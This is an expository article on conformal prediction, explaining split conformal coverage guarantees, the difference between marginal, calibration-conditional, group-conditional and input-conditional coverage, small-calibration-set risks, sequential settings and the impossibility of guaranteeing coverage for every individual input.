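# Marginal and conditional coverage in conformal prediction for sequential decisions

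## How conformal prediction works and what its coverage figure averages over

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible outcomes, called the prediction set. This set contains the true outcome with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The set is usually an interval when the outcome is a number, and a list of labels when the outcome is a category, such as a diagnosis. The method works with any model and assumes very little about the data. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form in 1998, and in 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the version that is now most common, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024).

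The 90% coverage figure is an average, and most of the method's difficulties come from what it averages over. A hospital's prediction sets can contain the true outcome for exactly 90% of patients overall and still miss it for every patient under 25, or for every patient in a single month.

### The procedure

The common version is split conformal prediction. It needs two separate batches of labelled data, one for training the model and one, the calibration set, for finding out how wrong the model tends to be. Write n for the number of calibration cases and α for the target miss rate, the share of misses the user accepts (0.1 for 90% coverage). The steps are these:

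1. Train a model on the first batch and choose a score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the outcome y fits the model's prediction at the input x. Larger means a worse fit.
2. Compute the score of every calibration case, using its true outcome.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, set the threshold to infinity.
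4. For a new input x, output every outcome y whose score s(x, y) does not exceed the threshold.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who wants to tell each new patient, as a range, how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Suppose the score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. With 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest error, the second largest of the 19. If that error is 6 mmHg, a patient with a predicted drop of 12 mmHg gets the interval from 6 to 18 mmHg.

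With only eight calibration patients, the calculation gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The threshold is therefore infinite and the set contains every possible outcome, which is correct but uninformative. Using the largest of the eight errors as the threshold would give coverage of only 8/9, or 88.9%. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration patients, a 95% target requires 19, and a 99% target requires 99.

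Using the absolute error as the score gives every patient an interval of the same width. Other scores let the width vary. One divides the error by an estimate of how noisy outcomes are at that input. Another, conformalized quantile regression, uses a model to estimate a low and a high quantile of the outcome, then measures how far the outcome falls outside them. For categories, a simple score is minus the model's estimated probability of the label, so the set contains all labels above some probability threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score leads to sets too large to use.

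Full conformal prediction trains on all the data and retrains the model for every candidate outcome. It doesn't set data aside for calibration, but it usually takes too much computation to be practical.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof consists almost entirely of counting ranks. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new case at its true outcome, which is still unknown. By step 4, the set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score.

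We assume for now that no two scores are equal, and rank all n + 1 scores from smallest to largest. If Sₙ₊₁ is below the threshold, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than Sₙ₊₁, so its rank is at most k. If Sₙ₊₁ is above the threshold, at least k calibration scores are smaller, so its rank is at least k + 1. Coverage therefore occurs exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.

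Now suppose that the new case is no different in kind from the calibration cases, so that its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. Then

P(the set contains the true outcome) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For the 19 patients there are 20 equally likely ranks, 18 of which mean coverage, and 18/20 is exactly 90%.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so by the same formula, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this upper bound to Lei and colleagues (2018). In small samples, the excess over the target is noticeable and varies with n. With a 90% target, 18 calibration cases give coverage of 18/19, or 94.7%, while 19 give exactly 90%. With 999 cases, coverage cannot exceed the target by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

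Ties between scores can invalidate the upper bound on coverage but not the lower bound of 1 − α, because a new score equal to the threshold counts as covered. In the extreme case, if every outcome has the same score, the threshold equals that score, so every outcome enters the set and coverage is 100%.

The "+1" in the formula for k matters in small samples. With 20 calibration cases, the ordinary 90% quantile is the 18th smallest score, which gives coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%, by the rank argument. The corrected rule uses the 19th smallest score, which raises coverage to 19/21, or 90.5%. Some papers omit the correction because its effect shrinks as n grows. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) omits it, so its coverage formula is ⌈n(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1).

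### Where exchangeability enters

The proof needs an assumption about the data only to show that the new score is equally likely to take every rank. That assumption is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data is the same in every order. Someone given the n + 1 cases in shuffled order therefore could not tell which one was new. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool of patients, even though these are not independent.

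Statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free because it holds for every exchangeable distribution, and finite-sample because it holds at the actual n, even when n is small.

Once the training data are fixed, only the calibration cases and the new case have to be exchangeable. A model trained years ago at another hospital can therefore be used, provided its training data are independent of the patients who come later. Calibrating on the training cases breaks the guarantee because the model has already adapted to them, so its errors on them are too small and the threshold comes out too low. A less obvious way to break the guarantee appears in one of the textbook's exercises, which involves training two models, calibrating both, and keeping the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. Each model alone would have had 90% coverage, but choosing between them this way favours the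 one that happened to fit the calibration cases better, without taking the new case into account.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. Suppose the doctor's model is so poor that the 18th smallest error is 20 mmHg instead of 6. The patient with a predicted drop of 12 now gets an interval from −8 to 32, which is nearly worthless as advice, but coverage is still 90%. In an Oxford master's dissertation, *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, Hulsman (2022) confirmed on synthetic and real data that calibration produces valid sets however accurate the underlying model is. Coverage of 90% is therefore not evidence of a good model, because a poor model makes the sets larger without lowering their coverage.

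### Five kinds of coverage

"90% coverage" can refer to at least five quantities, which differ in what varies and what stays fixed in the calculation. In the table, C(x) is the prediction set at input x, and the target for each quantity is 1 − α.

| Kind of coverage | Quantity | What is random | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) | The calibration set, the new input X and its outcome Y | The trained model |
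| Input-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X)), given X = x | The calibration set and the outcome | The model and the input x |
| Calibration-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X)), given the calibration set | The new input and its outcome | The model and the calibration set actually drawn |
| Group-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X)), given that X is in group G | The calibration set, the new input within G and its outcome | The model and the group G, named in advance |
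| Long-run | The share of steps 1, …, T at which the set contained the outcome | Nothing, once the sequence has happened | The whole sequence of inputs, outcomes and sets |

The rank argument alone establishes only the first row of the table. Hulsman holds the trained model fixed, as in the table, while Barber and colleagues also average over the training data. The guarantee is the same either way, because the argument works for each trained model separately.

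Prediction intervals can meet a marginal coverage target even if they always miss for one group. Suppose that 10% of patients are under 25, that their intervals never contain the true outcome, and that everyone else's always do. Marginal coverage is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 90%, which meets a 90% target. Barber and colleagues describe the same failure at a 95% target, where a doctor's statements could have no chance of being right for patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

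Split conformal prediction can produce this result even when used correctly. Suppose a model's error is larger for every patient under 25 than for any older patient. In a large calibration set, about a tenth of the scores belong to the under-25s, and these are the largest scores. A threshold that includes 90% of the scores therefore falls close to the boundary between the two groups. The intervals contain the outcome for nearly all the older patients and almost none of the under-25s, but measured coverage across new patients of all ages is about 90%.

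A 22-year-old in that clinic would want input-conditional coverage, a 90% chance of being right for a patient with their age, history and symptoms. This is the most demanding of the five, and when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee it for every distribution unless its intervals have infinite expected length. Group-conditional coverage is weaker because the 90% must hold for the under-25s as a group, but not necessarily for each of them. If input-conditional coverage holds at every input, averaging gives the same coverage for every group and for the whole population. The reverse does not follow, as the clinic's figures show.

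*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018) gives a milder example that is probably closer to what happens in practice. A method with an average error rate of 5% errs for 10% of men and for no women. Vovk remarks that both groups could be unhappy with the 5% figure, since the men get twice the promised errors and the women get larger sets than they needed. The paper sorts guarantees by whether they condition on the training data (including the calibration set), the input, the outcome, any combination of these, or nothing, which gives eight types. Conditioning on the outcome matters for classification. In a spam filter, it separates the error rate on genuine mail from the error rate on spam, and errors on genuine mail are usually worse for the user.

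Calibration-conditional coverage is the coverage on new patients given one particular calibration set. A hospital draws one such set, computes one threshold from it and uses that threshold for every patient who follows. If the set contains unusually easy cases, the threshold is too low for all those patients. Marginal coverage is the mean of calibration-conditional coverage over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The coverage the hospital actually gets varies around that mean, and varies less as n grows. Even a calibration set that gives exactly 90% coverage on new patients overall may give less than 90% for those under 25.

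The distinction affects how one tests a system. Counting hits on a single large test set estimates calibration-conditional coverage, pooled over all inputs, but does not show how the misses are spread across them. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues for measuring closeness to input-conditional coverage separately and provides a software package, covmetrics, to do so.

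Long-run coverage is a count, unlike the other four kinds of coverage, which are probabilities. Its definition doesn't require the data to be random, which makes it attractive when no assumption about the data seems safe. However, a method can easily achieve it with uninformative prediction sets. For example, a method could ignore its inputs, output the set of all possible outcomes for nine steps and the empty set on the tenth, and then repeat the cycle. Its long-run coverage would be exactly 90% after every tenth step.

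### Predictions made in sequence

So far there has been one calibration set and one new case. Many systems make decisions one after another instead, and for them the setting is a repeated protocol. At each step t = 1, 2, 3, …, the system

1. receives an input Xₜ,
2. forms a prediction set Cₜ from that input and whatever it has recorded at earlier steps,
3. acts, perhaps in a way that depends on the set,
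4. and then perhaps learns the outcome Yₜ.

Gibbs and Candès use a version without the action, in which the outcome always arrives before the next set is due. Work on online methods usually assumes this. The assumption suits forecasting tomorrow's share prices, since the price is known a day later, but is less suited to lending, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

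Recent papers have weakened the assumption. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the system receives the true outcome only if the prediction set contains it, so a miss reveals that the set was wrong but not what the right answer was. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) goes further. The system may hand a case to an expert instead of predicting, and when it does predict, it may not receive feedback on whether it was right.

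Besides missing outcomes, the protocol differs from the standard setting in three ways, and each undermines the claim that the new score is equally likely to take any rank.

Today's forecast error tends to resemble yesterday's. If the last few scores were large, the next one will probably rank high as well, and shuffling the sequence would destroy this pattern. This can happen even when every score has the same distribution. Barber and Pananjady (2025) point out in *Predictive inference for time series* that even short-range dependence strongly violates exchangeability, and that models using past observations as inputs worsen the violation. They also note that split conformal prediction often performs well on time series, so coverage does not necessarily collapse when exchangeability fails.

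The distribution may also drift between calibration and use. Gibbs and Candès give the example of markets that shift after new legislation or major world events. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution and a threshold covers 90% of them. If their mean then doubles, the same threshold covers only 1 − √0.1 of them, or about 68%. Independence does not prevent this loss of coverage, because draws from different distributions are not exchangeable even if they are independent. Gibbs and Candès's remedy, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), enlarges later sets after a miss and shrinks them after a hit.

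**Feedback from actions.** A feedback shift is a change in the data distribution caused by the system's own earlier predictions or actions. For example, a clinic that changes its treatment policy in response to its predictions may attract different patients, or change the condition in which the same patients return. Actions also determine which outcomes are observed, which matters even if the stream of patients stays the same.

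*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) distinguishes three long-run coverage figures. The first is the share of all steps at which the set for the chosen action contained the outcome. The second is the same share among only the steps at which the system took a particular action. The third, counterfactual coverage, is the share of all steps at which the set for that action would have contained the outcome if the system had taken the action every time. Suppose a clinic treats 80 of 100 patients, and its intervals for the outcome under treatment are right for 72 of them. Coverage among treated patients is 90%. If the intervals would have been right for only 10 of the 20 untreated patients, counterfactual coverage is 82%. The clinic can observe the 90% but not the 82%, because it never sees how the 20 would have responded to treatment. Those patients probably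 also differ from the 80 in the ways that led the clinic not to treat them, so the 90% may not apply to them.

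## One calibration set used for many predictions

With ten calibration patients and a 90% target, marginal coverage is 10/11, or 90.9%. If a hospital recruited ten new patients and recalibrated before every prediction, about that share of its prediction sets would contain the true outcome in the long run. But deployed systems usually calibrate only once, and that single threshold might cover 97% of new patients or only 80%.

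### The distribution of coverage

When the scores are independent and have no ties, the coverage of a single threshold has a known distribution. Let F(s) be the probability that a new case has a score of at most s. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, S₍ₖ₎, so its coverage on new cases is F(S₍ₖ₎). Applying F to each calibration score gives n independent numbers, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, in the same order as the scores. The coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. It is at most t exactly when at least k of those numbers are at most t, and each of them is with probability t. Hence

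P(coverage ≤ t) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) tʲ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This is the distribution function of Beta(k, n + 1 − k), a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as before.

The Beta distribution has mean k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage. Its variance is k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)), roughly α(1 − α)/n when n is large, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as much calibration data. The formula involves neither the model nor the distribution of the data, so a better model does not reduce the risk of drawing a calibration set that gives low coverage. Hulsman proves that when scores are tied, the chance of coverage falling below any given level is no greater than under the Beta distribution.

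With ten calibration patients, n = 10 and k = 10, so the distribution is Beta(10, 1) and the sum has a single term, t¹⁰. The chance that true coverage is below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and the chance that it is below 80% is about 11%. With n = 1000, the distribution is Beta(901, 100), whose standard deviation is about 0.95 percentage points, and about 19 in 20 calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works out an example with 30 calibration cases, where coverage falls below 85% about 15% of the time and below 80% about 4% of the time.

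Coverage measured on a test set will vary more than these figures suggest, because a finite test set adds noise. Hulsman shows that measured coverage follows a Beta-binomial distribution. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, its standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.95, so a reading of 88.5% is not a sign that anything has gone wrong.

The n in the formula is the number of independent cases, which can be far smaller than the number of rows in a data file. Ramos and colleagues analyse calibration data that come in clusters, such as many images of the same patient. In their extreme model, all scores within a cluster are identical. Suppose a hospital calibrates on 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten patients, and then uses the threshold on new patients. Under that model, coverage follows Beta(10, 1), as if the hospital had only ten images. Real images of one patient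 differ somewhat, so the effective number lies between ten and 1,000, and it may be much smaller than the hospital assumes.

More data also can't make up for a change in the population after calibration. In another of their examples, prediction errors follow a normal distribution and grow by 10% after calibration. This lowers coverage by about three percentage points at a 90% target, even if the calibration set is very large.

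### The colon tissue experiment

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the effect on a public collection of images of stained colon tissue. The task was to assign each image to one of nine tissue types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They split the first part into many small calibration sets, computed a threshold from each for a target coverage of 90%, and measured each threshold's actual coverage on the second part.

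Average coverage was above 90% for calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 images, as the theory requires. But 19% of the sets of size 10 gave coverage below 85%, and the shortfall disappeared only at size 200. The Beta formula predicts that 20%, 11% and 1.5% of sets at the three sizes will give coverage below 85%. The real classifier therefore behaved as the theory predicts, including in how much coverage varied between calibration sets, which users of conformal prediction tend not to hear about.

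Introductions to conformal prediction often stress that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. Kladny and colleagues argue that this suggests size doesn't matter, even though the claim in effect relies on a fresh calibration set for each round of predictions, which they consider infeasible in a clinic. A clinician who calibrates once on ten images could get "an unwarranted sense of safety".

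Guarantees for a single calibration set have existed for years. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that these guarantees are useful only when the calibration set is very large. Whether they are right depends on how many calibration points the guarantees require.

### Choosing a stricter level

Vovk proved the best-known guarantee of this kind in a paper that first appeared in 2012. It has a second parameter, δ, the accepted chance of drawing a bad calibration set. With independent data, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

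miss rate on new cases ≤ α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent quantities can stray from its expected value. To get a miss rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, the user subtracts the square-root term in advance and runs split conformal prediction at

α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 1000, the term is 0.039, so the user should ask for 93.9% coverage to be 95% sure of getting at least 90%. α′ must be positive, so n must exceed ln(1/δ)/(2α²), which is about 150 here. Vovk advises using a considerably larger n.

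Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but crude. Vovk also gives an exact version, which Hulsman turns into a rule for choosing the threshold. Let q be the true 90% quantile of the scores, the threshold one would use with unlimited data. The number of calibration scores above q is binomial, with n trials and success probability α. Hulsman's threshold is the (n − j)-th smallest score, where j is the largest number for which the chance of seeing at most j scores above q is no more than δ. This threshold falls below q only if at most j scores lie above q, which has probability at most δ. When there are no ties, no smaller calibration score gives this guarantee.

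The table compares the three rules for a 90% target and 95% confidence. Each entry gives the rank of the score used as the threshold, with the resulting average coverage in brackets.

| Calibration cases | Ordinary rule (no confidence attached) | Exact rule | Hoeffding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th (90.9%) | None | None |
| 29 | 27th (90.0%) | 29th (96.7%) | None |
| 200 | 181st (90.0%) | 188th (93.5%) | 199th (99.0%) |
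| 1,000 | 901st (90.0%) | 916th (91.5%) | 940th (93.9%) |

Kladny and colleagues are right when there are only ten cases. There is a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance that even the largest of ten scores covers less than 90% of new cases, so no finite threshold taken from the scores gives 95% confidence. But "very large" overstates what is needed at a 90% target. The exact rule works with as few as 29 cases, although at 29 it has to use the largest score. With 200 cases, it raises average coverage by about three and a half points. For 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the minimum rises to 299 cases, which could well be more than are available for a rare disease.

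Both sides have a point. The tools exist, and their statistical basis goes back to Samuel Wilks's 1941 work on tolerance limits, as Hulsman recounts. But a user who has seen only the marginal guarantee has no reason to look for these tools, and the ordinary rule includes no check for an n as small as ten.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in engineering in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. They work with models that stand in for slow physical simulations, such as simulations of the stress on an aircraft. Their overall datasets may be large, but the error differs between regions of the aircraft, and calibrating each region separately leaves few cases per threshold. They propose a corrected quantile level that gives a probabilistic guarantee for one calibrated predictor and approaches the standard level as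 the calibration set grows. For methods that estimate which states a physical system can reach, *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) starts from the desired confidence and uses the inverse of the Beta distribution function to work out how much data to collect.

### Variants without such a bound

The bound for split conformal prediction relies on keeping training and calibration data separate. Once the model is fixed, the calibration scores are independent, so their quantiles are close to the true ones when the calibration set is large. Other variants use the same data for training and calibration so that none has to be held out. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2023) asked which of these variants still guarantee coverage conditional on the drawn data.

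CV+ has a weaker guarantee of this kind. It divides the data into K folds of m cases, trains K models, each on all but one fold, and scores each case with the model trained without it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its miss rate is at most 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m). Its marginal guarantee has the same factor of two. The bound is loose. For 10,000 cases in ten folds, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it allows a miss rate of about 30%, but in practice the coverage of CV+ is usually at or above the target of 1 − α.

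Without further assumptions, neither full conformal prediction nor the jackknife+ (CV+ with one case per fold) has such a guarantee. Bian and Barber show that for any distribution in which no single input value has positive probability, there is a training algorithm for which, when n is large, coverage is close to 0% on a fraction of training sets close to α. Average coverage is still 1 − α because nearly all the other training sets give coverage close to 100%.

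The construction divides the possible inputs into many equally likely cells, numbered around a clock face. To predict at an input x, the algorithm adds up the cell numbers of all the other cases, going round the clock, and outputs an absurdly large value if the hand ends in a zone covering about a fraction α of the face. In full conformal prediction, the sum for a new patient runs over the training cases alone, so it is the same for every new patient. For about a fraction α of training sets, every new patient therefore gets an absurdly large prediction. The sum for a training case leaves out that case's own number, so the hand ends in a different place for each one, and only about a fraction α of the training errors are large. The threshold therefore looks normal even for the training sets where every new prediction is wrong.

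Bian and Barber call their counterexamples extremely unrealistic, so they also ran simulations with ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression, on 500 training cases with between 125 and 1,000 input variables. With a near-zero penalty, the fitted model becomes very unstable when the number of variables is close to the number of training cases. At 500 variables, full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ missed far more than 10% of the time in a large fraction of the trials. At 125, 250 and 1,000 variables, their miss rates stayed close to 10%. Split conformal prediction stayed near the 10% target throughout, even at 250 variables, where its model was unstable because it was trained on only half the data.

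This pattern led Bian and Barber to suggest that stability, where removing one training case barely changes the predictions, might be enough. Liang and Barber have since established guarantees under stability assumptions, according to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026). Split conformal prediction remains the safer choice for a model whose stability is unknown.

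### When the data decide how much to collect

All the results so far assume that n is fixed in advance. Suppose instead that a clinic adds calibration patients one at a time and stops as soon as the threshold drops below 6 mmHg, because it wants intervals narrow enough to be useful. The threshold drops when the errors so far happen to be small, which is also when its coverage is low. The clinic has in effect tried many calibration sets and kept one with small errors. Average coverage would be at least 90% for any calibration size chosen beforehand, but it may be lower for the size at which the clinic stops.

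Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, set out what a repair has to achieve. Let T be the time at which the analyst stops. Average coverage at T is at least 1 − α for every possible way of choosing T if and only if

E[minₜ coverage of the set at time t] ≥ 1 − α.

One direction holds because coverage at T can't be lower than the minimum over all times. The other follows from taking the T that always picks the worst moment. An analyst couldn't follow this rule without knowing the whole future stream, so the condition protects against more than actual stopping rules can do.

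Ordinary split conformal prediction does not meet the condition. In a simulation with 100 streams of 100,000 observations each and a 90% target, its lowest coverage along a stream averaged 83.8%. The time-uniform method raised this average to 89.0%, one percentage point below the target. At an 80% target, the averages were 68.4% for the ordinary method and 81.1% for the time-uniform method.

The method follows split conformal prediction but uses the 1 − α + uₜ quantile of the scores instead of the 1 − α quantile. The margin uₜ must be large enough that the probabilities of setting the threshold too low, summed over all times, stay within a fixed limit. The analyst can choose how to divide this limit among the times, for example by assigning most of it to times near t = 100 if the study will probably stop then. The margin shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so the prediction sets approach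 the size of ordinary split conformal sets.

Before that, they are larger. A companion version gives Vovk's type of guarantee at all times simultaneously. With α = δ = 0.1, its simplest formula uses the 945th smallest of 1,000 scores, while the exact rule for a fixed n would use the 913th. The formula's threshold is infinite for roughly the first 250 cases. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla note that a less tidy formula often does better in practice, but the sets are still larger than ordinary ones. On a collection of 4,601 emails, their sets contained both "spam" and "not spam" more often than ordinary sets did, though this became rare as data accumulated.

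The theorems also require observations to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. ACI and related online methods drop that requirement but target long-run coverage, which can conflict with good coverage from the current threshold. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla tested a version that keeps updating its score function on a stream whose mean shifted halfway through. Coverage fell at the shift and recovered as new data came in, but no theorem yet bounds the size of the drop or the recovery time.

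## Why coverage cannot be guaranteed for every individual input

A stricter threshold can ensure coverage for the population, but it does not control how the misses are distributed across patients. Two papers from 2012 showed that no useful method can guarantee input-conditional coverage for every data distribution.

### The impossibility theorem

An atom is an input that has positive probability. "Female, aged 40" is an atom if a clinic records only sex and age in years. Weight measured on a continuous scale has no atoms, because the chance that the next patient has exactly a given weight is zero.

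*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved the impossibility for numerical outcomes, and Vovk proved a version that also covers classification. Suppose a method has input-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α under every distribution of independent data. Then, whatever the actual distribution, its prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that is not an atom, so the expected length there is infinite. In classification, each label enters the set with probability at least 1 − α. With a 90% guarantee and the nine tissue types of the colon experiment, the average set would contain at least 8.1 labels.

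The shortest proof is in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Let P be the actual distribution, x an input that is not an atom, and y any outcome, such as a 500 mmHg drop in blood pressure. Let P′ be a second distribution that returns the pair (x, y) with probability ε and otherwise draws from P.

1. Under P′, a case with input x has outcome y with probability 1, because P itself has no chance of producing x.
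2. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including P′. If the method's n data points come from P′, its set at x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
3. A sample from P′ looks exactly like a sample from P unless it includes the planted pair, which happens with probability at most nε. With data from P, the set at x therefore contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
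4. Since ε can be as small as we like, that probability is at least 1 − α.

With 1,000 data points and ε equal to one in a billion, the planted pair appears in at most one dataset in a million. The data almost never show whether the pair exists, so the prediction set has to allow for it. The same holds for every other y, so the set's length must be infinite.

A method that guarantees coverage for every individual input must give very wide intervals even when outcomes vary smoothly with the input, because the proof holds however smooth the distribution P is.

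A method could guarantee 1 − α coverage for every input by ignoring the data and outputting the set of all possible outcomes with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, show that no method with this guarantee has smaller sets on average at a non-atom, an input value that has zero probability. If blood pressure changes had to lie between −50 and 50 mmHg, 90% coverage at such an input would require sets averaging at least 90 mmHg. The proof uses classical testing theory. A prediction set consists of the candidate outcomes that a test fails to reject, so small sets need a test that often rejects wrong candidates. When the data cannot distinguish wrong candidates from right ones, a test that rejects right ones at most 10% of the time also rejects wrong ones at most 10% of the time.

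### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

The theorem does not apply to atoms, which are inputs with positive probability. Because these inputs can recur, a method can calibrate for one using only the cases with that input. If there are finitely many inputs, it can compute a separate threshold for each, but this can take a lot of data. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases per input, so ten yes/no features, which give 1,024 possible inputs, require at least 9,216 cases even if patients are spread evenly across them. Twenty such features require more than nine million.

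Assumptions about the distribution can also make coverage at each input possible. If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise with constant variance, the prediction error divided by its estimated standard error has the same t distribution at every input. As Tibshirani and colleagues point out, the standard regression interval therefore has exactly the target coverage at each input, even in small samples. This exactness depends on the model being correct, an assumption of the kind conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

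Lei and Wasserman divide the input space into small cells and calibrate within each, which gives finite-sample coverage for each cell as a whole. If the outcome's distribution changes smoothly with the input, and the cells shrink at a suitable rate as data accumulate, coverage at individual inputs approaches the target. A clinic with 500 patients can't use this result to determine how close its coverage is to the target, because that depends on how smooth the distribution is.

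### Coverage for every subgroup above a minimum size

As a compromise, Barber and colleagues asked for coverage of at least 1 − α within every subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With δ = 0.1, coverage could fall below 1 − α for a rare type of patient, but not for any group defined by its inputs that includes at least a tenth of all patients. Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and letting δ shrink to zero gives input-conditional coverage.

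One way to achieve this is to run an ordinary method at marginal coverage 1 − αδ. For any subgroup G with probability at least δ,

αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and X ∈ G) = P(X ∈ G) · P(miss | X ∈ G) ≥ δ · P(miss | X ∈ G).

If a method's marginal miss rate is at most αδ, its miss rate within any subgroup G of probability at least δ is at most α, even in the worst case, where all the misses fall in G. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this requires marginal coverage of 99.5%.

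Barber and colleagues then proved that essentially nothing does better. If the inputs have no atoms, any method with this subgroup guarantee satisfies

expected length ≥ the minimum over c from 0 to 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L_P(1 − cαδ).

Here L_P(q) is the smallest expected length that intervals with marginal coverage q can have under P, even if their designer knows P. Each value of c gives a simple method that constructs an interval with marginal coverage 1 − cαδ, keeps it with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and otherwise outputs the empty set. Setting c = 1 gives the method just described, which always keeps the interval. When c = 0, the method outputs the set of all possible values with probability 1 − α and the empty set with probability α.

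If the noise is normal with the same standard deviation at every input, the minimum is at c = 1 for the cases in the table. The table gives the resulting bounds for α = 0.05 and the size of the smallest calibration set for which split conformal prediction gives a finite threshold.

| Smallest protected share (δ) | Required marginal coverage | Shortest interval, in standard deviations | Minimum calibration cases |
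|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3.92 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 5.61 | 199 |
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 6.96 | 1,999 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 8.11 | 19,999 |

Guaranteeing coverage within every group that makes up a tenth of the population makes the intervals 43% longer. The increase is larger when the noise has heavier tails. For a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the intervals become about 2.3 times as long.

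This extra length is unnecessary for the distribution in the table. An interval 3.92 standard deviations long, centred on the true mean, would cover 95% of outcomes at every input, and so in every subgroup. The extra length protects against subgroups with unusual outcomes. There are none here, but the data can't rule them out.

The proof starts with any set B of input–outcome pairs that has probability at least δ, such as the cases whose noise is in the outermost 10% of its distribution. It then considers a huge pool of cases in which B has the same share as under P. Because no single input value has positive probability, no two cases in the pool share an input. If the pool were the whole population, a patient's input would identify the case, so the cases in B would form a subgroup of inputs and the guarantee would apply to them. A modest sample from a huge pool is practically indistinguishable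 from a sample from P, so the method must also cover at least 95% of the cases in B under P, even when B consists of the most extreme outcomes.

Suppose the prediction sets do not vary with the data drawn, and they miss with total probability m greater than αδ. If m is at most δ, some B of probability δ contains all the misses. The miss rate within B is m/δ, which exceeds α and contradicts the guarantee. If m is larger than δ, B can consist entirely of misses, which also contradicts the guarantee. Marginal coverage for such sets must therefore be at least 1 − αδ. The terms with c allow for sets that vary at random.

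### How uneven coverage can be in practice

Marginal coverage partly limits how uneven coverage can be across inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that if marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, then at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, weighted by how common they are, has input-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. Otherwise, more than a share δ would have miss rates above α/δ, and the average miss rate would exceed α. With 95% marginal coverage (α = 0.05) and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of patients have coverage of 50% or more. Under this bound, guaranteeing 95% coverage for at least 90% of patients requires marginal coverage of 99.5%.

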